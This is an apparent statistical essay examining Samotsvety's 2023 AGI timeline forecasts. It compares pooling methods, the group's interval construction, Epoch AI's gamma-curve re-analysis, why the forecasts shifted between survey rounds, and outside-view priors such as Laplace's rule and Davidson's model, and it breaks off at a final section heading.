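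The forecasters' ranking also changes over the century. F4 gave the third-lowest probability for 2030 but the highest for 2100, at 93%. F1 gave the second-highest for 2030 but the third-lowest for 2100, at 78%. The forecasts for a single year therefore don't show who is more sceptical overall.

### The two forecasters with no 90% year

F1 and F6 entered "N/A" for the 90% year because they gave only an 80–90% chance that AGI would ever arrive. F1 cited the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. F6 cited existential risks other than misaligned AI and added that these grow as people use more advanced AI, for example in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

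F1 and F6 also expected AGI soonest, with medians of 2034 and 2035 and the highest probabilities for 2030. If we count only futures in which AGI arrives, their medians fall between about 2030 and 2033. This assumes an 80–90% chance that AGI ever arrives, so the new median is the year in which their probability reached half of that, or 40–45%.

An "N/A" and a date in the 2200s can come from similar forecasts. F6 and F7 both gave a 65% chance of AGI by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. For the year by which AGI is 90% likely, F6 answered "N/A" and F7 answered 2250. F7's answer leaves at most a 10% chance that AGI never comes, while F6 put that chance at 10–20%.

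The mean 90% year of 2164 leaves out F1 and F6, for whom that year never comes, but the average probabilities in the same row of the table include them. The mean is also a poor summary of the other six forecasters' answers. Three of them answered between 2075 and 2120 and three between 2200 and 2250, so the mean falls between the two groups.

The median of the six dated answers is 2160. If we treat the "N/A" entries from F1 and F6 as "never" and rank them after every year, the median moves to 2225. Only F4 and F5 thought AGI was at least 90% likely by 2100.

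### What the "confidence intervals" measure

Samotsvety also published 50%, 80% and 95% confidence intervals ("CI") for each of the six questions. For the median year, the 80% interval runs from 2030 to 2053. The forecasters' average probabilities imply only a 32% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2050, and three more years would add little, so the interval does not mean that they thought AGI 80% likely to arrive between 2030 and 2053.

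The intervals come from the standard deviation of the forecasters' answers, which measures how far the answers typically lie from their mean. For *n* answers *x* with mean *m*, it is

*s* = √[Σ(*x* − *m*)² / (*n* − 1)].

The group then added and subtracted a multiple of *s* around the mean. The multiple comes from the bell curve and is about 0.67 for the 50% interval, 1.28 for the 80% interval and 1.96 for the 95% interval. The median years have a mean of 2041.4 and a standard deviation of 8.99, so the 95% interval is 2041.4 ± 1.96 × 8.99, or 2024 to 2059.

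The intervals measure only how much the forecasters disagreed with each other. If all eight had given 2041 as their median, the standard deviation would have been zero and every interval for that question would have shrunk to a single year, however unsure each forecaster was about the date.

The intervals match the forecasters' answers fairly well for the probabilities. The 50% interval for AGI by 2030 runs from 26% to 35%, and exactly half of the eight answers lie within it. The intervals match the years badly because they assume a symmetrical bell curve, whereas forecasters can name a year two centuries away but not one that has already passed. The 95% interval for the median year starts a decade before the earliest answer and still excludes F9's 2060. The interval for the 90% year runs from 2008 to 2320, starting 15 years before the forecasters met.

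In a comment on Samotsvety's post, EdoArad argued that when people estimate how many years away AGI is, they are about as likely to guess twice the right number as half of it. EdoArad was discussing averages, but the same idea gives a better way to calculate intervals, using the logarithm of the number of years since 2022. The 95% interval for the 90% year then becomes roughly 2057 to 2447. This interval lies entirely in the future, but it still shows only how much six people disagreed.

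The published ranges aren't confidence intervals in the usual statistical sense either. Such an interval shows how precisely a sample estimates the average of a larger population. For the median year, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of eight and allowing for the small sample gives a 95% interval of about 2034 to 2049. But this would be informative only if the eight forecasters were a random sample of a larger group, and they were members of one small team who had chosen to take part.

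To get an interval for the date itself, a survey has to ask each forecaster for one. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked for the years by which the chance of advanced AI would reach 5%, 50% and 95%. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that their median answers were 2035, 2060 and 2120. The first and last of these years form a 90% interval for the AI's arrival, and its width comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty.

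The tournament's dates are not directly comparable with Samotsvety's, because the tournament's question required a publicly known system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and also meets standards for expert knowledge, programming and learning a video game. Samotsvety's closest equivalent to the tournament's interval runs from its average 10% year, 2026, to its average 90% year, 2164. That 138-year span is six times as long as the published 80% interval for the median year, even though it leaves out the two forecasters who had no 90% year.

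### The Taiwan footnote

In a footnote to the 2030 average, Samotsvety warned that the figure "depends significantly" on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan in the relevant period. The group didn't explain why, but Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, and AI developers need huge numbers of them. Samotsvety estimated that AGI is "roughly 20% more likely" without a blockade or invasion, but called this estimate highly uncertain.

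If the 20% is a relative increase, the chance of AGI by 2030 without a blockade or invasion is 31% × 1.2, or about 37%. If it means 20 percentage points, the chance is about 51%. The relative reading is a more natural reading of "20% more likely" and fits better with what forecasters were predicting about Taiwan.

The overall forecast is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely each one is. If *t* is the chance of a blockade or invasion in the relevant period, then

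31% = (1 − *t*) × (chance of AGI without trouble) + *t* × (chance of AGI with trouble).

*t* is lowest if trouble over Taiwan would make AGI by 2030 impossible, because the last term is then zero. In that case, *t* is 1 − 31/51, or 39%, on the 51% reading and about 17% on the 37% reading. Both figures would be higher if there were any chance of AGI by 2030 despite a blockade or invasion.

The group did not publish its own value for *t*, but *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists other people's forecasts. In May 2023, four months after Samotsvety's update, Metaculus users gave a 29% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and a 35% chance that it would blockade the island. The chance of at least one of these is between 35% and 64%, depending on how likely they are to happen together. An invasion would probably involve a blockade, so a figure near the lower end seems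 more likely.

The 51% reading is impossible if *t* is 35%. At 45%, it is possible only if trouble over Taiwan would cut the chance of AGI by 2030 from 51% to about 7%. That would be a very large effect for a crisis that might not start until 2029, when developers would already have bought several more years' worth of chips. The relative reading implies a smaller effect. If *t* is 35%, trouble would roughly halve the chance, from 37% to a little under 20%.

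The same list includes a forecast from six superforecasters, who thought a conflict less likely than Metaculus users did. In July 2021, their median forecast was a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. Their question covered a different period and did not count a bloodless blockade. If *t* were 14%, the chance of AGI without trouble could be at most 36%, slightly below the relative reading and far below 51%.

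The 31% average already allows for the risk of a blockade or invasion. Someone who otherwise agreed with the panel but was sure that neither would happen before 2030 would have put the figure at about 37%. The group published no similar adjustment for 2050 or 2100.

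## How were the individual estimates combined, and does the method matter?

The choice of average hardly matters for the January 2023 forecasts, because the usual methods give results within about two percentage points of each other. Epoch AI's re-analysis makes a bigger difference, raising the estimated chance of AGI by 2100 from 82% to 89%, because Epoch drew a smooth curve through each forecaster's answers before combining them. In 2022, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question, which changed the AGI figures by at most about one percentage point.

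### The geometric mean of odds

To take the geometric mean of odds for *n* forecasters, multiply their odds together, take the *n*th root, and turn the result back into a probability. If forecaster *i*'s odds are *o*ᵢ, the pooled odds *O* and the pooled probability *P* are

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) and *P* = *O*/(1 + *O*).

The eight forecasts for 2030 lie between 20% and 40%. Their odds multiply to

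0.639 × 0.389 × 0.351 × 0.538 × 0.667 × 0.493 × 0.250 × 0.299 = 0.00115.

The eighth root of 0.00115 is about 0.43, and odds of 0.43 correspond to a probability of 0.43/1.43, or 30%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer and is often easier. Here the average is about −0.846, and *e* to that power is again 0.43.

The plain mean of the same forecasts is 30.5%, which Samotsvety rounded up to 31%, so the two methods actually differ by only half a point. They also differ by half a point for 2050 (62.5% against 63.0%) and by just under two points for 2100 (80.8% against 82.5%).

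Samotsvety also published a geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, which gives 30%, 62% and 80%. A flaw of this method is that the chances of an event happening and not happening can add up to less than 100%. For 2030, it gives a 29.7% chance that AGI arrives and, if we apply it to the opposite outcome, a 69.2% chance that it doesn't. Scaling these up to total 100% turns the first into 30.0%, which is the geometric mean of odds.

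The methods' results differ much more when someone gives a probability close to 0% or 100%. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the plain mean is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. If the first forecaster says 0.01% instead, the plain mean falls only to 25.0%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%.

### Dropping the highest and lowest answers

A single extreme answer can therefore have a large effect on the geometric mean of odds. Dropping the highest and lowest answers, which is called trimming, guards against this. In Samotsvety's September 2022 survey, trimming left nine of the 11 answers.

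The group had already trimmed extreme forecasts six months earlier, when it estimated the nuclear risk to people in London. Samotsvety (2022) reported a pooled risk of 24 in a million without the most extreme forecasts and 3.1 in a million with them. The group chose the trimmed figure because the outliers were so extreme. The lowest estimate was one in ten billion, and a single forecast that low could cut the pooled risk to about an eighth of its trimmed value.

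The 2023 update doesn't mention trimming, and its figures match the untrimmed calculation. Trimming would have made little difference. Without the highest and lowest answers for each year, the geometric mean of odds is 30% for 2030, 64% for 2050 and 82% for 2100, compared with 30%, 63% and 82% with all eight forecasters included.

We can undo Lifland's trimming without the individual answers from 2022, because the two he dropped are the ends of the published range. The untrimmed average log-odds is nine times the trimmed average, plus the log-odds of the two dropped answers, all divided by 11.

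| September 2022 question | Trimmed (published) | Untrimmed (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 32% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 72% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 84% |

The estimate for transformative AI changes the most because one person gave it a 99.5% chance, or odds of 199 to 1. The lowest answer, 45%, is close to even odds and does little to offset that. We can't calculate the plain means for 2022 without the other nine answers. We also can't calculate the subgroup's untrimmed figures, because Lifland didn't publish the subgroup's lowest and highest answers.

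The 2023 panel had no such outlier, but if a ninth forecaster had given AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2030, the plain mean would have fallen from 31% to 27% and the geometric mean of odds from 30% to 18%. The geometric mean of odds would have been 29% with the highest and lowest answers removed. Trimming protects the result from a wildly overconfident forecaster, but it also discards an extreme forecast from someone who knows something the others don't.

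### Why use odds?

Samotsvety cites a recommendation by Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch, for its choice of method. His main argument is that the plain mean barely responds to differences between very small probabilities, even when those differences reflect strong evidence. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) illustrates this with one forecaster who says 10% and another who says either 1% or 0.1%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, the plain mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski adds that this greater sensitivity is an advantage only if we can take extreme forecasts at face value, and they may be overconfident.

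Sevilla's more theoretical argument is about new evidence. Suppose two forecasters, at 1% and 50%, agree that a new piece of evidence doubles the odds of the event. With the geometric mean of odds, the combined forecast is 17% whether they update before or after pooling. With the plain mean, it is 34% if they update first and 41% if they pool first. Statisticians call getting the same result in either order external Bayesianity, and it means that the group responds to evidence as a single rational person would.

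Critics reply that the evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. The one who said 50% had more reason to expect evidence for the event than the one who said 1%, so they deserve more weight once that evidence appears. If we start with equal trust and adjust the weights accordingly, the plain mean gives 41% whether we average before or after updating on the evidence. This is a good reply, and it leaves the theoretical case fairly evenly balanced.

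In tests on real forecasts, the geometric mean of odds did slightly better than the plain mean and the median. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this when they compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's proposal, ran a similar comparison on about 850 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, using Brier scores, where lower is better and 1 is the worst possible. The geometric mean of odds averaged 0.130, the median 0.134 and the plain mean 0.138. A forecaster who put 64% on the right answer every time would score about the same as the geometric mean of odds, and one who put 63% on it would score about the same as the plain mean.

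Simon M got a larger improvement by giving recent forecasts more weight, which lowered the score for the geometric mean of odds from 0.130 to 0.116. That wouldn't help Samotsvety, whose members gave their answers at about the same time. The typical Metaculus question in the test also had 78 forecasters and had already resolved. Nobody has tested pooling methods on questions that take decades to resolve.

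### When the plain mean is better

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to using the geometric mean of odds in every case. He imagined a choice between a guaranteed benefit worth 10 and a gamble that might pay 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of paying off and another gives it 0.1%. The plain mean is about 5%, which makes the gamble worth 25 on average. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%, which makes it worth only 5. Ord would take the gamble because there is a fair chance that the first expert is right, in which case it is worth 50 on average. With the geometric mean of odds, the second expert could make us reject almost any gamble by giving a low enough probability.

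In a more extreme example, two surveyors estimate the chance that a holiday flat will collapse tonight, one at 50% and the other at 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds gives a risk of about one in three million, but it would still be unwise to sleep there. Sempere answered that good forecasters would almost never disagree this much unless one of them had decisive information or something had gone very wrong. He would take the lower forecast seriously if the surveyor who made it were willing to bet heavily at those odds. He conceded that the plain mean might be safer with experts who are sometimes catastrophically wrong.

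Sevilla accepted part of the objection. The plain mean is right if exactly one of several models is correct and we don't know which, because the overall probability is then the average of the models' answers, weighted by how likely each model is to be correct. He still preferred the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts from people who have already weighed all the evidence they know of, including each other's views. Epoch AI followed this distinction in its literature review, using a weighted plain mean for mathematical models and a weighted geometric mean of odds for judgment-based forecasts.

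Samotsvety's members fit the second description better. They discussed the question together, and each gave an overall judgment rather than the output of one model. But someone who thinks either the panel's optimists or its sceptics have completely misunderstood AI could reasonably prefer the plain mean. Choosing it wouldn't change any decision based on the 2023 numbers.

Ord also gave an example in which no average works. Three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. A player with the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Any average of the two forecasts is 50%, so combining them correctly depends on knowing what information they are based on.

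### Should the group have been more confident than its members?

Some forecasters "extremize" a pooled probability by raising its odds to a power *d* greater than 1, which moves it away from 50%. For example, 70% might become 80%, and 30% might become 20%. They reason that each person has only part of the evidence and is suitably cautious, but the group has all of it and should be more confident. In the test by Satopää and colleagues, an extremized geometric mean of odds performed best.

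Samotsvety didn't do this. In a footnote to its London estimate, the group wrote that Sevilla had since proposed a more complex method, which it had not fully understood and considered more prone to overfitting. That method was probably a form of extremizing, and overfitting here means choosing a value of *d* that suits past questions by luck. Some members found it more elegant to pool each forecaster's deviation from a base rate, but that method had been tested less.

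Extremizing would have changed the 2023 results more than any other choice in this section. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a power that depends only on the number of forecasters:

*d* = *n*(√(3*n*² − 3*n* + 1) − 2)/(*n*² − *n* − 1).

For eight forecasters, *d* is 1.6. Applying it to the geometric mean of odds changes the probability of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 21%, by 2050 from 63% to 70%, and by 2100 from 82% to 92%.

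These figures assume that the forecasters all started from 50% before considering any evidence, which is a strange starting point for AGI arriving within seven years. If they had all started from 10%, the forecast of 30% would mean that they had all found evidence for early AGI, and extremizing would raise it to 49% instead of lowering it to 21%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the starting point, which nobody asked the forecasters for.

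Samotsvety was probably right not to extremize its average, which would have meant pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. Extremizing corrects for evidence that forecasters haven't shared, but the members had met to share their arguments, and most had read the same report on AI risk. The case for extremizing is therefore weaker here than on a public website where users don't know each other. Even on Metaculus, some of the benefit may have come from the early years, when users were too cautious.

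### Epoch's curves

David Atkinson re-analysed the forecasts for Epoch AI's literature review. For each forecaster, he fitted a curve showing how the probability of AGI rises over time, then combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds. Epoch lists the results as 28% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median year of 2043. In the comments on Samotsvety's update, Atkinson gave 59% for 2050 but otherwise the same figures.

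The advantage of a curve is that it gives a probability for every year, which let Epoch compare forecasts that answered different questions. Atkinson used gamma distributions, in which the probability that AGI has arrived after *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = [1/(Γ(*k*)*θ*^*k*)] ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*.

The number *k* controls the shape of the curve, and *θ* controls how far it spreads over time. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. When *k* is 1, AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already.

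The idea came from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, choosing the *k* and *θ* that minimised the sum of the squared errors, and then took the plain mean of the curves. Adamczewski explains that the geometric mean of odds fails in a later survey of AI researchers because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% for almost any year. A single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, unless someone else is at 100%, in which case it is undefined. Samotsvety's eight forecasters were less certain, so Atkinson avoided this problem.

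A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so, as Adamczewski points out, it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's answers but generally not through three. Samotsvety's forecasters each gave five or six answers. When the fit is poor, the curve tends to miss the 10% or 90% point rather than the median.

Epoch's results show signs of this. Its pooled curve reaches 10% in 2024, although none of the eight forecasters put the 10% point before 2025. No reasonable average of their actual answers could be earlier than all of them, so the curves must have put too much probability on the first year or two.

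The gamma curves also moved the median. If we instead draw straight lines between each forecaster's answers and pool the probabilities year by year, the pooled probability reaches 50% between 2040 and 2041, whether we use the plain mean or odds. Samotsvety got almost the same result, 2041, by averaging the median years. Epoch's median is two years later because of the shape of the gamma curve, not because of any difference of opinion about AI.

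### Why Epoch's figure for 2100 is higher

A gamma curve approaches 100% over time. F1 and F6 gave a 10–20% chance that AGI would never arrive, so no gamma curve can represent their views in the long run. This is the obvious explanation for why Epoch's estimate for 2100 is 89% while Samotsvety's own geometric mean of odds is 82%.

To test it, we can fit curves to these two forecasters' answers by least squares, counting years from 2023. F1's probability for 2100 rises from the stated 78% to about 97%, and F6's from 80% to about 88%. If we change these two answers and keep the other six, the geometric mean of odds for 2100 is about 87%. The fits to F1 and F6 therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the difference, though that share could change somewhat depending on how Atkinson fitted the curves.

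A gamma curve fits F1's forecast particularly badly, because the forecast jumps around 2029 and almost stops rising after 2050. The best-fitting curve is at about 25% in 2028, compared with F1's 10%, and keeps rising through the second half of the century.

The rest of the difference must come from the other six forecasters, whose stated answers give only 84% when we pool them without F1 and F6. Gamma curves approach 100% quickly once they are high, while forecasters often remain doubtful even about distant dates. F5, for example, gave AGI a 73% chance by 2050 and 91% by 2100. A constant yearly chance from 2023 that gave 73% by 2050 would give 98% by 2100. Atkinson's curve for F5 need not have this shape, but it has the same difficulty matching both answers.

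Pooling with odds makes these errors worse. Raising F1 to 97% and F6 to 88% adds about three percentage points to the plain mean for 2100 but almost five to the geometric mean of odds, because the odds at 97% are about nine times those at 78%. Adamczewski found that replacing gamma curves with more flexible ones barely changed the combined results of a large survey. This finding is less reassuring for a panel of eight, two of whom explicitly rejected the assumption behind the curve.

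Epoch AI warned that its extrapolations would fail to capture respondents' beliefs "in some important ways". For 2100, Samotsvety's 81% or 82% better summarizes what the eight forecasters thought. Epoch's curve is more useful for years that nobody asked about, such as 2040, as long as readers don't rely on its earliest and latest parts.

### A straight line through the answers

EdoArad, the commenter who noticed that the probabilities rise with the logarithm of time, used a simpler formula for the whole panel. The chance of AGI by year *y* is roughly

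*P* = ½ log₁₀(*y* − 2022) − 0.15.

This gives a probability of AGI of about 30% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 79% by 2100, reaching 50% in 2042. The 2030 and 2100 figures are close to the plain means, but the 2050 figure is about six points below its mean.

The formula describes only the middle of the forecasts. It gives a probability of zero in 2024 and passes 100% in the early 2220s. EdoArad acknowledged that a better curve would stay between 0% and 100%. He left out the two "N/A" answers when fitting this one.

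### The figures in circulation

Writers who quote the January 2023 round may use any of the three sets of figures below, which all come from the same eight people. Samotsvety didn't calculate the geometric mean of odds for the years, since a year has no odds. The average year by which they gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving, 2164, leaves out F1 and F6.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
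|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean (Samotsvety) | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Geometric mean of odds (Samotsvety) | 30% | 63% | 82% | – | – | – |
| Gamma curves pooled with the geometric mean of odds (Epoch AI) | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

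## Did the group come to expect AGI sooner between the two rounds?

The group probably did come to expect AGI sooner, although some of the apparent change may come from the new definition. The September 2022 survey put the chance of AGI by late 2042 at 32%, and the January 2023 forecasts imply about 50% for the same date. The new pooling rule explains almost none of that gap, and the change of membership could explain only part of it. Samotsvety attributed the change to its members having thought more about the question and seen new evidence.

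### The same date in both rounds

In the 2023 update, Samotsvety called its old figures "a bit lower than our current forecasts". Its forecast for 2100 rose from 73% to 81%. Nobody gave a probability for 2042 in the second round, so there is no new figure to compare with the earlier 32%.

We can estimate each forecaster's probability of AGI by September 2042 if we draw straight lines between their answers. F3, for example, gave a 50% chance by 2039 and 70% by 2050, which implies about 57% by September 2042. The eight estimates range from 36% for F9 to 64% for F1, with an average of 53%. Epoch AI's fitted curves reach 50% in 2043, so they imply slightly less than 50% by late 2042.

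"A bit lower" fairly describes the change for 2100 but understates the change for 2042, where the odds of AGI more than doubled. On average, the 2023 forecasters gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by about 2031, and the 2022 panel's average reached that level more than a decade later.

Epoch AI called the new timelines "significantly shorter". It had first published its comparison of forecasts, *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), on 17 January, four days before Samotsvety met, and then had to replace the group's old numbers. A gamma curve drawn through the two 2022 figures reaches 50% in around 2060. Samotsvety's median was 2043 by 27 January, when Sevilla (2023) announced the review in *Literature review of TAI timelines*.

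### Pooling, membership and chance

The change in pooling method is the easiest explanation to rule out. Pooling the 2023 estimates for late 2042 by Lifland's 2022 method gives 54%, and undoing his trimming leaves the earlier figure at 32%.

The membership changed slightly between the two rounds. Eight people appear in both posts: Tolga Bilge, Greg Justice, Jared Leibowich, Eli Lifland, Jonathan Mann, Nuño Sempere, Pablo Stafforini and Misha Yagudin. Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov took part only in 2022, and the 2023 post thanks two new people, Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur. That post thanks ten people but lists only eight forecasts, so at least six of the forecasts came from members of the 2022 panel, and perhaps all eight did.

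If the three people who left were unusually sceptical, their departure would have raised the average. For example, if each had given a 20% chance of AGI within 20 years, the other eight would have had a pooled forecast of 38% in 2022, which would explain about six points of the roughly 20-point rise.

It is much harder to explain the whole gap by the change in panel members. All eight of the 2023 estimates for late 2042 are above the 2022 panel's pooled figure of 32%. Suppose the two newcomers gave the two highest estimates and the six returning forecasters had not changed their minds. One of the other five people on the 2022 panel must then have given that survey's highest answer, 70%, because none of the 2023 estimates is that high. The remaining four would all have had to answer about 10%, the lowest answer anyone gave, to bring the pooled figure down to 32%. That is barely possible arithmetically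 and very unlikely.

Forecasts like these can also vary from week to week for no good reason, but random changes largely cancel out in an average. If each person's odds typically moved by a factor of two, independently of everyone else's, the pooled odds of eight people would typically move by a factor of only about 1.3. They rose by a factor of about 2.4. Chance is a better explanation if the forecasters all moved together, for instance because one persuasive argument dominated the January meeting. We can't check this because there is no record of the discussion.

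### A different question

The change of definition is harder to dismiss. The 2022 definition required AI to transform the world, while the 2023 one required only a machine that could pass the adversarial Turing test. A forecaster who expected such a machine to arrive some time before the transformation would therefore have given an earlier date in the second round without changing any belief about AI.

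The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some evidence of how much wording can matter. Its superforecasters gave a median year of 2060 for an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test and some other tests. But Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked about AGI in almost the same words as the foundation, in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% by 2070. The experts showed a similar gap, with a median year of 2046 for the tests and a 25% chance of the foundation's kind of AGI by 2070.

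These results don't isolate the effect of the definition. The later survey had more than twice as many superforecasters as the tournament question. It also offered no reward for accuracy and asked for a probability instead of a year. But the gap is so large that the definition probably accounts for a good part of it.

A delay between a machine first being able to pass the test and AI transforming the world could also account for most of the change in Samotsvety's figures. Suppose every forecaster expected that delay to be 12 years. Moving the 2023 averages back by 12 years gives about 32% by late 2042, the same as in the earlier survey, and about 77% by 2100, four points above it. A delay would affect the 2042 figure much more than the 2100 figure. The data show that pattern, but a real change of mind about the next two decades would also produce it.

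The best evidence against this explanation is that the group didn't offer it. Samotsvety described the earlier survey as having asked for "a similar probability" and attributed the difference entirely to changes in the forecasters' thinking and evidence. This account is somewhat credible because most of the panel had answered both questions. But the group may not have considered how much the definition mattered, and 12 years is not an absurd delay for a technology that has to spread through the whole economy. Someone would have had to ask the same people both questions on the same day to separate the two effects.

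### The group's own reasons

One reason given in the update was that the forecasters had had more time to work through the arguments on both sides, including how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they heard. People who expect AGI soon have a strong motive to write about it, while people who expect it later often work on something else. A forecaster who reads a lot about AI may therefore see many good arguments for early AGI and few against it, even if the best arguments on each side are equally strong.

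The usual correction is to trust the arguments a little less. The group didn't report its conclusion, but its probabilities rose, so the members may have decided they had been correcting too much. Or they may have kept the same correction and been persuaded by something else.

The update warns of another selection effect, since members who found AI important or interesting may have been more likely to join the discussion. This could have made the forecasts too high in both rounds, but it would explain the increase only if the effect was stronger by January.

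The forecasters had also moved towards what the update calls "more direct considerations": how AI would progress from year to year, how likely a slowdown was, and whether there would be a war over Taiwan. Their approach was apparently not very systematic. On the day of the update, a commenter asked under it whether the group was also making short-term AI forecasts, which would show how much to trust the longer ones. Yagudin replied that he had recorded some "soft expectations" about the next generation of language models and encouraged others to do the same. He didn't intend to publish his on the forum, and he had not yet written down his year-by-year expectations in reasonable detail.

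Finally, the forecasters had used the latest AI systems a lot and had seen other people build new applications on top of them. They also mentioned that Microsoft had been in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. More money would pay for larger models, but the news should have changed the forecast only as much as it surprised them. Someone who already expected AI companies to attract huge investment in 2023 would have learned little from it.

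The update doesn't name ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, between the two rounds. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, reports that ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates. At least one of Samotsvety's forecasters had probably used it by late January, and it may be one of the "state of the art systems" the group had in mind.

People could reach similar forecasts without having seen ChatGPT. Epoch AI recorded the Metaculus forecast for AGI on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out. The forecast was 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100, all within two points of Samotsvety's averages the following January.

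In the comments on the 2022 survey, a reader asked what could move the forecast by ten percentage points. Yagudin, a member of Samotsvety, replied that new findings on scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves with more computing power and data, could definitely do so. Four months later, the implied figure for 2042 was about 20 points higher, but the update cited no such findings.

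### Laplace's rule

According to the update, some forecasters still gave "substantial weight" to more sceptical estimates from Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors. Both start from the outside view and don't account for what current AI systems can do.

In the case of AGI, Laplace's rule treats each year since the field began as one attempt that might have succeeded. The usual starting point is 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. By 2022 there had been 66 years without AGI, so the textbook form of the rule gives a 1/68 chance of success in the next year and a 67/68 chance of failure. If that year also fails, the chance of failure in the following year rises to 68/69, and so on. The chance of 20 more failures is

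67/68 × 68/69 × … × 86/87 = 67/87,

because every number between 67 and 87 cancels. That leaves a 20/87 chance, or 23%, that AGI arrives within 20 years. The same calculation gives 54% by 2100. Both figures are below the September 2022 survey's 32% and 73%.

Before there were any failures to count, the rule gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, even though ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, argues that these high starting probabilities make the later results too high as well. The results also depend on the length of an attempt. If each month, rather than each year, counts as an attempt, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

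### Why Davidson's estimates are lower

Davidson kept the idea of repeated attempts but chose a more realistic chance of success in the first year. He looked at how long other ambitious technologies had taken, how often inventions had transformed society, and how long mathematicians had taken to settle famous conjectures. In the comments on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he added that milestones had taken more than 50 years on average even among the best examples of quick and dramatic progress, and that his list left out the many projects that failed.

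He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central choice. If the first-year chance is 1/*N* and *n* years have passed without success, his basic model gives the chance of success within the next *m* years as

*P* = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. If *N* is 300 instead, the chance of AGI in the 20 years from 2022 falls from 23% to about 5% (20/385).

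The past failures matter much less in this version. Under Laplace's rule, 66 years without AGI cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/68. Under Davidson's central choice, they cut it only from 1/300 to 1/366, since someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. (The first-year chance appears as 4% in Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the report. That is apparently a slip, as 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1 in 300.)

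AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1956, so calendar years may be the wrong thing to count. Davidson also defined an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so many more attempts would fit into the coming years. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8% when he counted researchers' work, and to 15% when he counted computing power. He combined the three versions, gave an initial 10% weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built, and arrived at 8% by 2036. Epoch AI lists his estimates as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

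Davidson intended these figures as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. His model deliberately leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it. He acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. The forecasters had good reason to adjust his figures, but how much they should have done so depended on how well they could judge AI progress directly.

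Epoch AI thought that this move from the outside view to the inside view was a large factor in Samotsvety's shorter timelines. The passage of time can't have shortened them, because every year without AGI lowers the outside-view estimate. The forecasters could only have raised their forecasts by giving the outside view less weight, and the change would have had to be large. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of AGI by late 2042 at 60% based on recent progress alone, and at 9% based on Davidson's model. They would have to give the model 55% of the weight to arrive at 32%, but only about 14% to arrive at 53%.

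F8 and F9 gave the lowest probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so they are probably the members who still relied on the outside view. But F9 may instead have used Holden Karnofsky's published forecast. Epoch AI's curve for that forecast gives 24%, 44% and 67% for those years, with a median of 2060, which matches F9's answers except for a one-point difference in 2030. This could be a coincidence, or F9 may have decided that Karnofsky, who had weighed several models including Davidson's, was a better guide than any one of them.

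## How much weight can the forecasts bear?

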